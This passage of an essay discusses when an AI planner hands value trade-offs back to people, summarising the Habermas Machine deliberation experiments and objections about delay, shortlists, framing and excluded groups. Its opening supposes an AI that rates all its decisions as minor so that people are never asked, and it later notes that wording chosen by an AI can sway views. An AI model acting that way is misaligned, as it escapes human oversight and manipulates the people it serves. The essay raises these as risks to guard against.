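Hill assumes that someone has already decided how important each choice is. An AI that rates its own decisions could call them all minor and never ask people to decide. Even if it rated each one correctly, it could miss their combined effect, since 10,000 minor choices that all count Ann's points at 0.6 amount to a major policy. The people who set the threshold should therefore rate the stakes of the policy as a whole.

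### Deliberation with an AI mediator

If the people who receive the choice disagree, an AI may be able to help them talk it through. The largest experiment, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank these and criticise the winner, which the system then revises.

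In 75 groups of six, one member acted as a human mediator, trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just rewarding their own effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms, and groups ranked those lower.

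Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions. Support for the majority position rose, although the revised statements gave minority criticisms more than proportional weight. The same pattern appeared in an online assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. The system's language model, Chinchilla, was already old at the time, so these results may understate what current models can do.

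People can agree on a statement more easily than on who should lose. Everyone can accept a carefully worded statement without settling whether Ann's points count for more than Ben's, and groups in the experiment didn't have to divide anything among themselves. The system also needs a rule for choosing the winning statement. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, the system's predecessor tried several, from adding up everyone's predicted approval to considering only the most dissatisfied member. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people could sway a total by exaggerating.

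### Objections to handing back

**Delay is also a choice.** According to the same essay, the United States took 20 years to agree on new rules for allocating kidneys, and patients lived under the old ones throughout. Whatever is in place while people deliberate has an advantage it may not deserve. The planner can limit this by setting a deadline. Suppose Ann and Ben each lose 0.1 points for every day of delay. Choosing Z at once can never be more than 1.83 points worse than the best option, so waiting 19 days loses more than even a perfect answer could recover. If nobody answers in time, Hill's rule is to choose the option that is best at the highest level of confidence available, which here is X. Hill also describes English judges who must decide a hard case but can declare it fit for appeal. An AI that has to act could similarly flag its decision for review.

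The shortlist affects what people end up choosing. If the planner narrows W to between 0.45 and 0.55, Z drops off the list before anyone sees it. The AI should therefore publish which options it removed and which weightings would bring them back. Near copies of one option can also crowd a list, which is why the Habermas Machine uses a voting method that stops similar statements from splitting the vote.

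**People may defer to the AI's framing.** Describing X as "Ann gets 8 instead of 2" may win it more support than describing it as "Ben gets 4 instead of 10". Tessler and colleagues report that biases in the AI did not explain how opinions moved in their groups, but their participants had no reason to suspect that the system favoured an outcome. The system can show some people the first wording and others the second. If the answers depend on the wording, the planner has learned little about the weights and should leave W unchanged.

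Some of those affected, such as young children and future patients, can't take part. According to the essay on AI mediation, language models may also predict people's views less accurately if they write in non-standard English, so participants' views may not count equally. If Ann's side answers and Ben's cannot, the panel will probably say that w exceeds 1/2. The planner could draw the panel at random from everyone affected, as Tessler and colleagues did for their assembly, and appoint someone to speak for those who can't take part. Until that person agrees, the panel's answers shouldn't remove the weightings that favour Ben.

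**Deliberation may not reduce the disagreement.** If half the panel says w exceeds 1/2 and half says it doesn't, every weighting in W still has a supporter. The panel can then look for a procedure instead of a weight, such as the lottery that is worth 6 to each person. Even partial agreement helps. If the panel settles on a range from 0.45 to 0.55, X and Y both remain options, but neither can be more than 0.6 points worse than the other. Boutilier and colleagues suggest telling the parties to a negotiation how much they could still gain by continuing, so that they can stop when the gain no longer justifies the effort.
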